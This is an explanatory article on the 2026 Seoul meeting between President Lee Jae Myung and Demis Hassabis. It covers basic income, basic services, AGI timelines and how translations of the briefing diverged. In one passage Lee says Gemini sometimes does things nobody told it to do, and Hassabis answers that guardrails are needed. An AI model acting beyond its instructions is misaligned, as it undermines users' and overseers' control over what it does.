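# Lee Jae Myung and Demis Hassabis on basic income in an AI economy

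## The meeting in Seoul and its background

On 27 April 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, met Demis Hassabis at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. They discussed AI safety, AI's effect on jobs and how to distribute the wealth it creates. Lee asked whether the AI era was the time for a basic income, meaning a regular cash payment to every individual without a means test or work requirement. According to the presidential office, Hassabis agreed on the need for one. He added that the state should consider guaranteeing everyone basic services, such as housing and health care, free or at low cost.

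The meeting started at 3 p.m., according to Lee Sung Jun's Diplomacy Journal article *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*. The fullest press account, Asia Economy's *President Lee*, quotes the two men's opening exchanges directly. Most of the rest, including the part about income, comes from Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, who attended the meeting and briefed reporters afterwards.

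### The occasion and the people

Hassabis had landed in Seoul the day before, on his first visit in ten years. In 2016 his laboratory's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one at the city's Four Seasons Hotel. Yi (2026) notes in *Google to open AI campus in Korea* that many people date the modern era of AI from that match. The president told Hassabis that the match had shocked the whole country, and asked if he knew how famous he was there. Hassabis had brought a gift, a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had signed.

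Hassabis came partly for the anniversary and partly on business. He met the president and the science ministry first, then executives at Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026). Heejin Kim and Hyunjoo Jin of Reuters quoted him as hoping to "instigate new joint projects" with Korean chip and robot makers. On 29 April he played a short commemorative game against Shin Jin-seo, a leading Korean professional.

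Lee wanted the meeting because his government aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, behind only the United States and China. He has met several technology executives to further that goal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia came in October 2025, and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank came in November. Kim told reporters that such people ask to see the president because Korea has semiconductors, factories, stable infrastructure and skilled workers. Each side wanted something from the other, so Hassabis had little reason to dispute an idea that Lee was known to favour.

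Lee is known to favour basic income. According to the Office of the President's summary of his career, he was mayor of Seongnam, a city just outside Seoul, from 2010 to 2018 and governor of the surrounding Gyeonggi province from 2018 to 2021. He ran cash schemes for residents in both posts. Moon reports in *Lee Jae-myung Advances to Presidential Election... 'Basic Income Controversy' Inevitable* that when Lee won his party's presidential nomination in October 2021, he promised to make South Korea the first country in the world with a universal basic income. He lost that election and won the next one, in 2025. He told Hassabis that he had been discussing the subject for more than 20 years.

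Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which built AlphaGo and later AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He says he has spent 30 years on AI research. That background makes him a natural person to ask how soon machines will be able to do most human work. He has no comparable expertise in designing a welfare state, and he does not seem to have claimed any.

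The guest list also suggests that nobody had planned a session on social policy. Hassabis brought Google's global head of public policy, Wilson White, and the head of Google Korea. Asia Economy lists the Korean attendees as the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and the president's chief of staff, policy chief, senior secretary for AI and spokesperson. It names no minister for labour, welfare or finance.

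### The research agreement and the AI campus

Later that day Hassabis and Bae signed a memorandum of understanding at the Four Seasons, the hotel where AlphaGo had played. It covers joint research in science and technology, training in AI skills, and the responsible use of AI. The ministry's main interest is its K-Moonshot project. The project aims to raise the country's research productivity to fifth in the world by 2030 and to apply AI to 12 national missions by 2035, in fields such as biotechnology, energy and semiconductors.

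Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) describes the scientific side of the partnership. The company will start by exploring joint work with Seoul National University, the technical university KAIST and three biology research hubs that the ministry runs. The tools on offer include AlphaFold, the weather model WeatherNext and AI co-scientist, a system of AI agents that helps researchers propose and check hypotheses. More than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold. The company will also work with Korea's AI Safety Institute and look into internships for Korean students. Much of the text states intentions ("explore", "look forward to"), as is usual in such announcements.

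The most concrete promise is an "AI Campus", where Korean scientists and startups are to work with Google's researchers. Google DeepMind says it will be inside Google's Seoul offices. Asia Economy's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea* describes it as a complete overhaul of Google's existing campus for startups. Google for Startups had suspended operations there from 13 March, promising news of a "next chapter".

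Reports of Kim Yong-beom's briefing differ on two points about the campus. Kim and Jin report that he called it the first of its kind in the world, while Asia Economy reports that he called it the first outside the United Kingdom. Either claim requires a narrow definition of a campus, because seven weeks earlier Google had opened a centre in Berlin as a hub for researchers from Google DeepMind and two other Google divisions, as Matias (2026) announced in *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin*. The reports also differ on how Hassabis answered Korea's request that Google send at least ten researchers. In Yi's report Hassabis accepted on the spot, while in the Reuters report he said he would consider it. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the exact wording of other claims from the same briefing.

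Kim said the campus would open in 2026, but Google DeepMind's announcement gives no date. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced an opening.

### The agenda

On the morning of the meeting, Asia Economy's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea...Meets President Lee for AI Cooperation* listed the main topics as AI-driven innovation in science and the responsible use of AI. It also mentioned training talent and Korea's effort to build its own AI models, but not jobs or income. Afterwards, Kim said that the two men had "discussed basic income at length", in a Korea Herald report that the Turkish research centre ANKASAM republished as *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*. Lee most likely raised the subject himself.

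They began with safeguards. Lee said that he often uses Gemini, Google's AI model, and had heard that it sometimes does things nobody told it to do. He asked whether that was a bug. Hassabis answered that a model can go off in a slightly different direction when its instructions are imprecise, and that developers have to build in what he calls guardrails. He expected the need for them to grow as companies give AI systems more autonomy. Lee then said that the world lacks common rules for the safe use of AI. Hassabis agreed, and attributed this to competition between companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. He wanted countries such as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore to work out a broader framework together. His interest in safety seems to have gone beyond courtesy. Two days later, in *It was a huge honour to meet with President @Jaemyung_Lee in Seoul*, Hassabis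 (2026) thanked Lee for a "thoughtful exchange about AI safety" and the use of AI in science.

The conversation then moved from safety to AI's effects on society. Lee and Hassabis agreed that AI could help with low growth, climate change and health care, but could also be used in wars or widen the gap between rich and poor. Lee stressed the need to prepare for unemployment. Hassabis thought the effect on jobs was hard to predict, but said the economy would need a new model, with a fresh look at what work is and how to redistribute wealth.

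Lee also asked DeepMind to become a core partner in a "Global AI Hub", a centre that Korea plans to set up with the World Health Organization and other international bodies to spread the gains from AI more widely. Hassabis praised the plan and said that Google would look for ways to take part. The same passage of the briefing, in Lee Sung Jun's rough English version, mentions an understanding with Indonesia to form a "global AI basic social coalition". This probably refers to the "basic society", President Lee's name for a programme in which the state guarantees the essentials of life through both income and services. If so, the president's office had tied its AI diplomacy to his social programme before Hassabis arrived.

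### The forecast of AGI by 2030

Lee asked when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. Hassabis uses the term for an AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go, but it could not write a letter or explain the game's rules to a child. An AGI could do all of these things and also learn an unfamiliar office job, much as a capable new employee does.

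In Asia Economy's translation of Kim's briefing, Hassabis expected AGI "within the next five years, possibly by 2030". Lee Sung Jun gives "specifically by 2030", which sounds much firmer. The rough date is the same, but both phrases are English renderings of a Korean official's summary, so neither reliably shows how confident Hassabis sounded. Hassabis also said AGI would change society more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

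He has since acted as if he meant it. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a message to staff, which Google published in Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what comes next. He is not a neutral observer, since Google sells the technology whose arrival he predicts.

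Lee's single five-year term ends in 2030, so on Hassabis's forecast AGI could arrive while he is still in office or just after. A national cash payment or a large housing programme can easily take until then to legislate and set up. But the forecast concerns what machines will be able to do. How many people lose their jobs, and when, will also depend on what the machines cost to run, how quickly employers reorganise around them and what the law allows. Hassabis himself said the effect on jobs is hard to predict, so outcomes could vary widely even if he is right about 2030.

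### Cash and services

An explainer by Asia Economy defines basic income as a fixed sum that the government pays regularly and automatically to every individual, with no conditions. People receive it regardless of their wealth, marital status, employment or willingness to work. Unemployment benefit does not qualify because it stops when the recipient finds a job, and a state pension does not qualify because only older people get it. A single payment to the whole population, such as many governments made during the Covid-19 pandemic, does not qualify because it is not regular. Politicians often use the term for schemes that lack one or more of these features.

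Under a basic services programme, the state provides services directly or pays for most of their cost. The Japanese economist Eisaku Ide, who proposed a programme under that name, defines basic services as those that everyone needs or may need. His list in *"Basic Income" and "Basic Services"* (2021) consists of medical care, nursing care, education and welfare for disabled people. The list that Kim attributed to Hassabis consists of housing, education, transport and health care. It is more ambitious in at least one respect, because it includes housing, which most people in rich countries buy or rent on the market.

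A bus fare shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a city can afford to spend the price of a monthly bus pass on each resident, either by giving out cash or by making the buses free. A nurse who rides to work every day does about equally well either way. Her retired neighbour, who walks everywhere, would much rather have the cash for groceries. If the cost of running the buses then doubles, the cash covers only half the nurse's travel unless the city raises the payment. If the buses are free, she is unaffected and the city has to find the extra money. In a district that no bus serves, free travel is worthless, but residents can put cash towards a taxi.

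People who receive cash can choose how to spend it, but they bear the risk that prices rise. If the state provides services instead, it bears that risk, but the services help only people who need what it offers and live where it offers it. A government can provide some of both, as Lee's basic society is meant to do.

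## What was said about basic income and how it was reported

Kim Yong-beom is the only known source for the exchange on basic income. Reporters heard only the opening remarks, about Go, Gemini and guardrails, and Asia Economy published a story on those alone. It later published a longer article that also covers jobs, redistribution and basic income, and attributes that part to Kim. The longer article's headline includes the tag "Comprehensive", which Korean newspapers use for updates to earlier stories.

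Hassabis presumably spoke English, and an interpreter translated his words into Korean for the president. Kim summarised them in Korean for the press, and newspapers translated that summary into English. The phrase "principles of capital markets" may therefore not be his wording. One general remark does seem to be in his original English, that AI will be "very beneficial for the world" if people use it properly. It appears in IANS's *S. Korea's President Lee, Google DeepMind CEO discuss responsible use of AI* (2026), an Indian agency's version of a report by the Korean agency Yonhap. No outlet seems to have published his English words on basic income.

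Translation can change even a remark that a reporter wrote down on the spot. Asia Economy published two English versions of its long article, and they differ in the small talk. Hassabis calls the AlphaGo match "important" in one and "an important match to win" in the other. The versions also give the head of Google Korea different names, Koo Yoon-gu and Yun Goo.

Lee Sung Jun's article in Diplomacy Journal is probably the closest English version of Kim's text, although it never names Kim. Asia Economy quotes Kim as saying that Korea's strategic value is rising to an "irreplaceable level", and the same sentence appears in the Diplomacy Journal article as plain narration. The article also calls Hassabis "Representative Hassabis", a literal translation of *daepyo*, the usual Korean title for the head of a company. It appears to be a barely edited translation of the briefing, so it is useful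 for what it includes but unreliable for exact wording. For example, it reports Hassabis urging "Korea, the U.S., and Singapore" to work together on AI safety, just after he has named American rivalry with China as an obstacle. Yi gives the United Kingdom instead of the United States, which makes much more sense.

Kim may also have slanted the account, since he was describing a conversation between his boss and a famous guest on a subject his boss has promoted for decades. He has his own views on the subject too, and on 12 May, fifteen days after the meeting, he proposed a "Universal Citizen Dividend", which would return to the public part of the excess profits of chipmakers and other AI infrastructure companies. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reports that the presidential office called this his personal view. Kim is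 unlikely to have invented anything, since Hassabis was still in Seoul and could have contradicted him, but he had more reason to pass on Hassabis's agreement than any reservations.

### "Job justice"

The conversation moved from unemployment and Hassabis's call for a new economic model to basic income. English accounts describe this model differently. In one version of Asia Economy's article it "rethinks the definition of work", and in the other it would "redefine the concept of work". IANS writes that it "redefines work", and Lee Sung Jun writes that Hassabis asked for a model that considers "job justice". All four accounts also mention the redistribution of wealth.

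"Job justice" is almost certainly a mistranslation. Korean has two words pronounced *jeongui*, one meaning "definition" and the other "justice". Their Chinese characters differ, but modern Korean text rarely prints those, so the two words usually look identical. A translator seeing *jeongui* near a phrase about redistributing wealth could easily pick the wrong meaning. The other three accounts all use "definition" or something like it, though two of them come from the same newspaper, so there are two independent readings against one. The phrase "job justice" is also unusual in English, and nobody else attributes it to Hassabis.

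The choice between a call for justice at work and a call to redefine work affects what Hassabis seems to believe. The first would make him sound like a trade unionist, while the second raises questions such as whether a society with little paid employment should count caring for a parent as work.

The accounts also differ on who proposed the new model. IANS reported that Hassabis "agreed on the need" for it, which suggests that the idea was President Lee's. Asia Economy and Lee Sung Jun both present it as Hassabis's own response. IANS also omits his caveat that the effect on jobs is hard to predict, which makes him sound more confident. In Asia Economy's alternative version he is more tentative, and thinks it necessary only "to consider new economic models". Hassabis most likely introduced the idea himself, in general terms, while admitting that he did not know how many jobs AI would affect.

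### President Lee's question

President Lee then turned to basic income. In the Korea Herald report that ANKASAM republished, Kim says that the president mentioned his 20 years of discussing the subject and asked whether the AI era is "precisely the time" for it. Asia Economy quotes the president as asking, "isn't now the time when basic income is truly needed?" The newspaper got the quote from Kim, so these may not be his exact words. If the wording is right, President Lee phrased the question to invite a yes.

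Other outlets changed the question. *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026), from MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reports that Lee Jae Myung asked whether the AI era makes basic income "more necessary". Someone could answer yes and still oppose a basic income if they thought the case for it had grown from very weak to fairly weak. In Lee Sung Jun's version, the president asks "whether AI is needed now, in this AI era". This is plainly a slip, probably because Korean speakers often leave out the subject when it is obvious and the translator supplied the wrong one.

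Kim and Jin of Reuters made the most consequential change. They write that President Lee raised the need for a "base wage" in case AI causes job losses. A wage is payment for work, which a basic income does not require, and adding "in case of job losses" makes the proposal sound like a form of unemployment insurance. Someone who read only this report would not know that the president was asking about unconditional payments to the whole population.

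Kim said that the two men discussed basic income "at length", but they probably had only a few minutes for it. The meeting started at 3 p.m., and Yi's report of Kim's briefing first went online at 4:09. Yi updated it two hours later, so the first version may not have included the briefing. If it did, the two men covered Go, Gemini, global rules, AGI, science, jobs, basic income, the Global AI Hub and the campus in about an hour, presumably with an interpreter. Even a few minutes of talk would fill a page or more, so Kim's summary of this part, which is only a few sentences long, leaves out most of what they said.

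### Hassabis's answer

Three sources report that Hassabis agreed basic income is necessary: the Korea Herald (in ANKASAM's copy), Asia Economy and Lee Sung Jun. None of them reports that he named an amount or a date, or said whether he meant South Korea or the world in general. They also don't say whether he had in mind a payment people could live on or a small supplement to wages.

In all three accounts, Hassabis then talks about basic services. The Korea Herald reports that he saw "also a need to consider" having the state provide them. "Also" suggests that he wanted services in addition to cash, and no account has him proposing services instead. By Kim's account, he agreed with cash payments in one clause, then moved on to four kinds of service, the role of markets and the gains from robots. This is weak evidence that he was politely changing the subject, since people often agree briefly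 with a point and spend longer on what they want to add. The accounts suggest that he supported cash and wanted to add services, but none reports which he would choose if a government could afford only one.

The reports also differ on what Hassabis said about services. In the Korea Herald, he suggests that the state consider providing basic services in a way that incorporates the principles of capital markets. In Lee Sung Jun's version in the Diplomacy Journal, he takes it for granted that the state "should provide" the services, and only how to bring in capital markets needs consideration. That version also leaves unclear whether capital markets relate to the cash payment or to the whole economic model. The Korea Herald's sentence is better English, but that may only be because an editor tidied it.

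The versions also differ on the word "capital". Asia Economy's alternative version has "market principles", while its other version, the Korea Herald and Lee Sung Jun all refer to capital markets. "Market principles" normally means competition and prices, for instance letting several clinics compete for publicly funded patients. Capital markets are where people buy and sell shares and bonds, so that phrase suggests investment and ownership. Kim probably said "capital markets", because a translator is more likely to drop a puzzling word than to add one. It is harder to tell whether Hassabis said it. An interpreter working quickly could have turned a remark about capitalism, or about markets in general, into the Korean for "capital markets", and no later translator could have corrected the mistake.

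### Robots and workers

The least certain part of Hassabis's answer is what he said about robots. The Korea Herald report omits the remark. Asia Economy reports that he mentioned "linking increased productivity from robots to worker support". In Lee Sung Jun's more specific account, Hassabis said that as robots replace jobs and raise productivity, the gains should support "workers who train robots".

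Suppose a car factory has a skilled welder wear sensors for six months while a robot learns to copy her movements. The robot then takes over the welding, and the factory saves money. On the broad reading, some of the savings would support workers in general, including people who have never worked with a robot. On the narrow reading, the money would go to the welder and others like her because the robot's skill came from them, so it would be closer to a royalty than to welfare. Neither scheme is a basic income, because both pay people for being or having been workers.

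The narrow reading may be closer to Kim's words. Asia Economy compressed this part of the briefing into one sentence and could easily have dropped a detail such as who trained the robots, which a translator is unlikely to have invented. But translators do scramble words, and a suggestion to support training for workers replaced by robots could have become support for workers who train robots. This explanation is also plausible because retraining is a much more common proposal. Without a third account, no one can say more than that Hassabis wanted some of the gains from robots to reach workers.

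### How far to trust the briefing

A few of Kim's other claims from the same afternoon can be checked. One is his account of Hassabis's forecast of AGI and its effects on society. Hassabis repeated the forecast to reporters later that day, when he signed the research agreement. Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026) quotes him as predicting ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Kim relayed the substance of the forecast correctly and, if anything, toned it down.

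Reporters heard the conversation about Gemini, so Lee Sung Jun's summary of it can also be checked against their accounts. President Lee asked about Gemini acting without instructions, but the summary describes a joke about its "unexpected answers". This makes a safety problem sound like an everyday annoyance. The summary keeps Hassabis's main point, that AI needs guardrails, but leaves out what worried the president.

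Reports conflict on how Hassabis answered Korea's request for ten Google researchers, apparently because Kim described the answer in two ways. Yi quotes Kim as saying that Hassabis "agreed to actively consider" sending researchers, immediately before the sentence in which Hassabis "instantly accepted" the request for ten. Asia Economy and Lee Sung Jun also report both statements. Reuters reported only the cautious one.

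The simplest explanation is that Hassabis readily agreed to look into it. An official who wants the researchers could in good faith describe that as instant acceptance. But the difference would matter to a manager budgeting for ten extra salaries at the campus.

Kim could have treated the answer on basic income in the same way. "Agreed on the need for basic income" could mean an emphatic yes, or something like "we will certainly need to think about things of that kind", which many people who oppose a universal payment would also say. Kim's record on the AGI forecast suggests that Hassabis did respond favourably and bring up services, markets and robots. Kim's record on the ten researchers suggests that he might describe a willingness to consider something as a commitment. Describing Hassabis as sympathetic to basic income "according to the presidential office" would be reasonable, but saying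 that he endorsed any particular policy would be a mistake.

### What the outlets led with

Basic income was not the main story for most outlets. The Korea Herald gave it the most prominence. Its headline is about guardrails and the future of AI, but the first sentence mentions basic income, and half of the short text that ANKASAM republished is about it. Asia Economy put safety in the headline and mentioned the basic income discussion in a line underneath.

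| Account | Main emphasis | President Lee on basic income | Hassabis's reply on basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Herald, via ANKASAM | Guardrails and AI's future | Asks if the AI era is the time for it | Agrees; adds services and capital markets |
| Asia Economy | Safety | Asks if now is the time for it | Agrees; adds services, capital markets and robots |
| Lee Sung Jun | Cooperation in AI technology | Garbled question | Agrees; adds services, capital markets and workers who train robots |
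| MLex | Global rules for AI | Asks if AI makes it more necessary | Not reported |
| Kim and Jin | The AI campus | Raises a "base wage" | Not reported |
| IANS | Responsible use of AI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yi | The AI campus | Not reported | Not reported |

Yi's report in the Korea Times omits jobs and income, although it draws on the same briefing and covers the campus, the research agreement and global rules in some detail. Reuters' *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (2026) has a similar emphasis. This is a normal news judgement, because Google has promised to build the campus and nobody made any commitment in the exchange on basic income.

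Financial News, a Korean business daily, led with Hassabis's forecast of AGI and his plans to meet Samsung, SK and Hyundai. Its English text contains another translation slip, with AGI arriving "within five years" in the headline but "brought forward by five years" in the first sentence. That evening the newspaper also published an editorial, *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026). The full headline ends with "as an AI Powerhouse", so the newspaper was treating the visit mainly as an opportunity for Korean industry.

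At least one Korean report did open with the economic questions. Ground News' *DeepMind chief holds separate meetings with heads of Korean conglomerates in Seoul* (2026), which gathers coverage of the visit from many outlets, includes a summary saying the two men met to discuss "job creation and wealth redistribution". In the other accounts, President Lee worries about job losses, so "creation" is probably another mistranslation, perhaps of a Korean phrase that just meant "jobs".

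Readers abroad were less likely to learn that Hassabis had agreed with President Lee about basic income. The Reuters report, which American local radio stations carried on their websites, doesn't include a reply from him. In the Yonhap report that reached India through IANS, he agrees to a new economic model, but there is no mention of basic income. The Korea Herald, Asia Economy and a little-known diplomatic magazine reported the agreement in English, and all three were repeating Kim's account.

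### What Google published

Google's own texts do not settle the matter. Google DeepMind's partnership announcement (2026), published on the day of the meeting, includes a photograph of Hassabis with President Lee. It covers science, the campus and training but does not appear to mention basic income. It mentions employment only as something that AI will improve: AI capabilities are becoming "the foundation for future employment and innovation". A few hours earlier, by Kim's account, Hassabis had told the president that the effect on jobs was hard to predict.

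Hassabis's thank-you post two days later did not mention jobs, redistribution or basic income. He also gave a public talk at a Google event in Seoul that week. Son (2026), in *Google DeepMind says AGI frontier will open a new renaissance*, quotes him as promising a "new renaissance in which humanity prospers" and describes his theme as "AI for everyone". President Lee had ended their meeting with a similar slogan, "AI for All". Such a slogan could mean anything from free access to Gemini to a share of Google's profits.

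These omissions may mean little. Companies rarely take sides on welfare policy in a country where they are about to open a campus, and a short thank-you post can't cover everything. Hassabis may have meant everything Kim attributed to him but preferred not to repeat it under Google's name. Still, Kim is the only source for his agreement on basic income.

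## The call for a new economic model

Kim Yong-beom said Hassabis told President Lee that the economy would need a new model, which would mean rethinking what counts as work and how to redistribute wealth. That could include almost anything from a slightly higher tax on companies to the end of wages. Hassabis also discussed the subject in English several times between December 2025 and July 2026, and those remarks are better evidence of his views than the briefing. Kim and Lee both discussed the subject again in July.

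### Three meanings

Someone who calls for a new economic model could be making any of three claims. Suppose AI takes over most of the work at a firm of 100 accountants, and its profits rise as its wage bill falls.

One claim is that the government should redistribute more within today's economy. It would tax the firm's profits more heavily and spend the money on cash payments, retraining or public services. The same people would own the firm, and most of the accountants would be expected to find other jobs.

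Another claim is that more people should own the companies and machines that produce wealth. The accountants, like everyone else, might hold shares in the firm or the AI's maker through a pension fund or a state fund, and would then receive part of the profits.

The most radical claim is that paid work will stop being the main source of income. If so, most of the accountants would never find another job that supported them, and neither would most other people. This claim is a prediction, while the other two are proposals. A government could tax AI companies more even if everyone still worked, but redistribution or shared ownership would have to become very large if the prediction came true.

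### What Hassabis has said himself

Hassabis made his clearest remark about basic income in December 2025, on Google DeepMind's podcast. The host, Hannah Fry, told him that his co-founder Shane Legg expects that the exchange of labour for resources will no longer work the same way after AGI. According to the transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis replied that he would not be surprised if the world needed new economic systems. "Maybe things like universal basic income are part of the solution," he said, but added that this was only what people could model now and that there might be much better systems.

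His example of a better system was a kind of direct democracy in which residents would use credits to vote on local spending, such as a playground or an extra classroom. Those whose past choices had turned out well might get more influence in the next vote. He said economist friends of his were brainstorming such ideas. But voting on what a community buys would not give an accountant who had lost her job money for rent. The system could not replace a basic income, which suggests that he had not thought the alternatives through.

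Hassabis said more about ownership on the podcast 20VC, in an episode dated 7 April, 20 days before the meeting in Seoul (20VC, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, 2026). When the host asked about inequality and the concentration of wealth, Hassabis suggested, according to the Versolexis transcript, that pension funds should perhaps buy into all the big AI companies, or that every country should have a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that does so. He also asked how to redistribute the gains if only a few people receive them, and mentioned "providing infrastructure and other things". He did not bring up basic income in that answer.

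Hassabis takes a fairly conventional view of jobs in the next few years. On 20VC he said that new technologies had always destroyed some jobs and then created others, often better paid. He did not promise that this would happen again, because he thought AGI would be a bigger change than the internet or mobile phones. He had said much the same in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to notes by Stellar Moments, he expected the usual mix of job losses and gains in the near term, with AI affecting junior jobs and internships that year. After AGI, he said in the forum's transcript, "we would be in uncharted territory".

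Hassabis is much bolder about the long run. At Stanford University in May, he said that the world "has to" adopt a new type of economic system (McDowell, 2026). He doubted that any system tried so far would work, because people designed them all for a world of scarcity. He expects AI to help create a "post-scarcity" world in the next 10 to 30 years, with plentiful energy and materials from across the solar system. The headline of *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts a "10- or 15-year shakeout" before the renaissance. An economic model designed for abundance would not help people who lose their jobs during the shakeout.

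He was wrong to say that AI would make the world "non-zero sum" for the first time, meaning that one person's gain would no longer have to be another's loss. Ordinary trade already benefits both sides, and economies grew for centuries without AI. His point about scarcity is stronger, because prices and wages exist largely to ration scarce goods and labour. But some things, such as land in central Seoul, will stay scarce however capable machines become, which is a problem for a plan that includes housing.

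### His complaint about economists

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he was "a little bit astounded" by how sceptical economists are. They ask him where AI shows up in GDP, but he wants them to start planning for a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution. He hopes for a new thinker of John Maynard Keynes's stature.

His interviewer, Jonathan Levin, an economist and Stanford's president, had just mentioned Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", which predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about 15 hours a week. Keynes was about right on wealth, but full-time employees still work more than twice as many hours as he predicted. Greater wealth did not end paid work, but AGI could be different if it makes most human labour less valuable, which the machines of the 20th century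 generally did not.

The economists' question about GDP is also fair, since a government can only redistribute gains that exist. But many economists now share his sense of urgency. Turing Post's *If We Must Act Now on AI* reports that over 200 people from economics, AI research and the technology industry, including at least 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". The statement warns that AI could transform the economy even more than the Industrial Revolution did.

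Hassabis seems to regard the economics as the easier problem. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos, quoted by Stellar Moments, he said he worried more about the "purpose and meaning" that people get from their jobs. This may be why his remarks on economic policy have stayed general.

### How well this fits the briefing

Much of what Kim relayed sounds like Hassabis. Hassabis had talked about "new economic systems" in December, and he used the phrase "new economic models" in a July essay. Two of the odder parts of the briefing also have close parallels in his April interview. The part about capital markets resembles his comment about pension funds buying shares in AI companies, and the part about basic services is close to his comment about infrastructure. Kim probably did not invent either part.

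The wording about capital markets remains uncertain, though, because the press could have used it to report a remark about another of Hassabis's favourite ideas. At Stanford he said that the "capitalist engine" could work for good. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, will earn money from medicines for richer countries and then find cures for diseases of poorer ones without needing a return.

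Hassabis's reported agreement that basic income is needed fits less well with his other statements. In December he had said only that it might be part of the solution. He could have become more convinced by April, but he did not mention basic income when 20VC asked him about inequality, or in his July essay. He most likely said something similarly tentative in Seoul, and either the interpreter or Kim's summary left out the qualification.

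### Kim Yong-beom's new role for the state

Kim set out his own ideas in a series of Facebook posts in July. Edaily's *Kim Yong-beom Proposes a 'New Theory of the State'* (2026) reports that he wants to redefine the economic roles of the state and public finance for the AI era. Cho (2026) quotes the main post, from 17 July, at length in *Kim Yong-beom Presents New Theories of the State and Public Finance for the AI Era*. Kim cites "We Must Act Now" and says it eased some of the anxiety he had felt while writing controversial posts.

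The post is about "relations of production", Karl Marx's term for who owns the means of production and who works for whom. Kim splits the subject in two. The "micro" part covers how companies share their profits, relations between labour and capital, and how large manufacturers treat their subcontractors. He thinks governments know enough about this to choose from existing options, and says the labour and industry ministries have started to discuss it.

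He plans to concentrate on the "macro" part, the relations between the state, companies and finance. He asks how public finance can go beyond redistribution to organise productive capacity and build abilities the country will need later. He admits that there is neither enough theory for this nor a tested policy model.

Kim Yong-beom made the idea a little more concrete in later posts. *Kim Yong-beom: AI Demands a Huge Physical Base* (Kim Ji-yeon, 2026) reports that on 18 July he argued that AI needs a physical base as large as heavy industry's, and sometimes larger. Three days later he wrote that the state should organise markets rather than produce or control. According to *Kim Yong-beom: The State in the AI Era Organises Markets* (Park, 2026), he wants the state to help markets over thresholds they cannot cross alone and then step back. For example, the state might pay for a power line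 that no single data centre company would build, and leave the companies to compete for customers.

This is closer to industrial policy than to welfare. South Korean governments did something similar in the 1970s, when they steered money into steel, shipbuilding and chemicals, though they intervened much more heavily than Kim proposes. The proposal also shifts the emphasis from May, when he suggested a dividend for every citizen. A retired bus driver would receive that dividend directly, but she would gain from a new power line only if it led to more growth and the government passed some of the proceeds on to her. Kim may well want both. Early in July, according to Edaily's *Kim Yong-beom: The Scale of Korea's Economy Has Changed* (2026), he called for investment in future industries and young people to create a larger surplus, and that surplus could pay for larger dividends.

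### The San Francisco declaration

President Lee presented his version of the call to business leaders on 24 July. Most of his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026) promotes South Korea as a supplier of chips, a place to test AI and a hub for international cooperation. In the last of its four parts, he says Korea is "actively deliberating on a new model of distribution" so that the benefits of AI reach everyone. He adds that no country has a complete answer yet, and that Korea wants to "deliberate, experiment and seek out new solutions" with others.

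Lee calls the goal an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which the state would guarantee every citizen's fundamental rights, "from education to healthcare", more firmly than it does now. Both services are also on the list Kim attributed to Hassabis. But the declaration does not mention basic income or any other cash payment, although income is half of what Lee usually means by a basic society. He may have thought investors were the wrong audience for it. He also announced an "AI for All" project for late 2026, which would bring AI into public services and daily life for all 50 million Koreans but would not give them a share of the money AI makes.

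### Who has endorsed what

| Claim | Hassabis in his own words | Hassabis according to Kim | Kim Yong-beom | Lee's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More redistribution | Yes, by a method he leaves open | Yes, including basic income | Yes, but public finance should do more than that | Yes, with the model still under discussion |
| Wider ownership | Suggests it, with a "maybe" | Possibly, if "capital markets" is right | Asks for new relations between state, companies and finance | Not mentioned |
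| End of paid work as the main source of income | Expects a new system after AGI, but stops short of this | Wants to rethink what work is | No; his "micro" agenda assumes that companies still employ people | Not mentioned |

All three men want to spread the gains from AI more widely, but none has clearly said that paid work will stop being the main source of income. Legg came closest, in Fry's paraphrase, and Hassabis did not object when she put the idea to him. The question affects how large a basic income would need to be, because a payment that tops up wages can be far smaller than one that replaces them.

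### Whether the phrase commits anyone

A sceptic could say that calling for a new economic model commits nobody to a policy, since a trade union leader and a Google shareholder could both do it and then oppose each other's plans. Hassabis can be specific. His July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body for advanced AI, funded mostly by the industry. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. That plan made the headline of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On the economy, Hassabis only asks which new models would help everyone thrive and says that technologists alone should not decide, which is reasonable modesty but requires nothing of Google.

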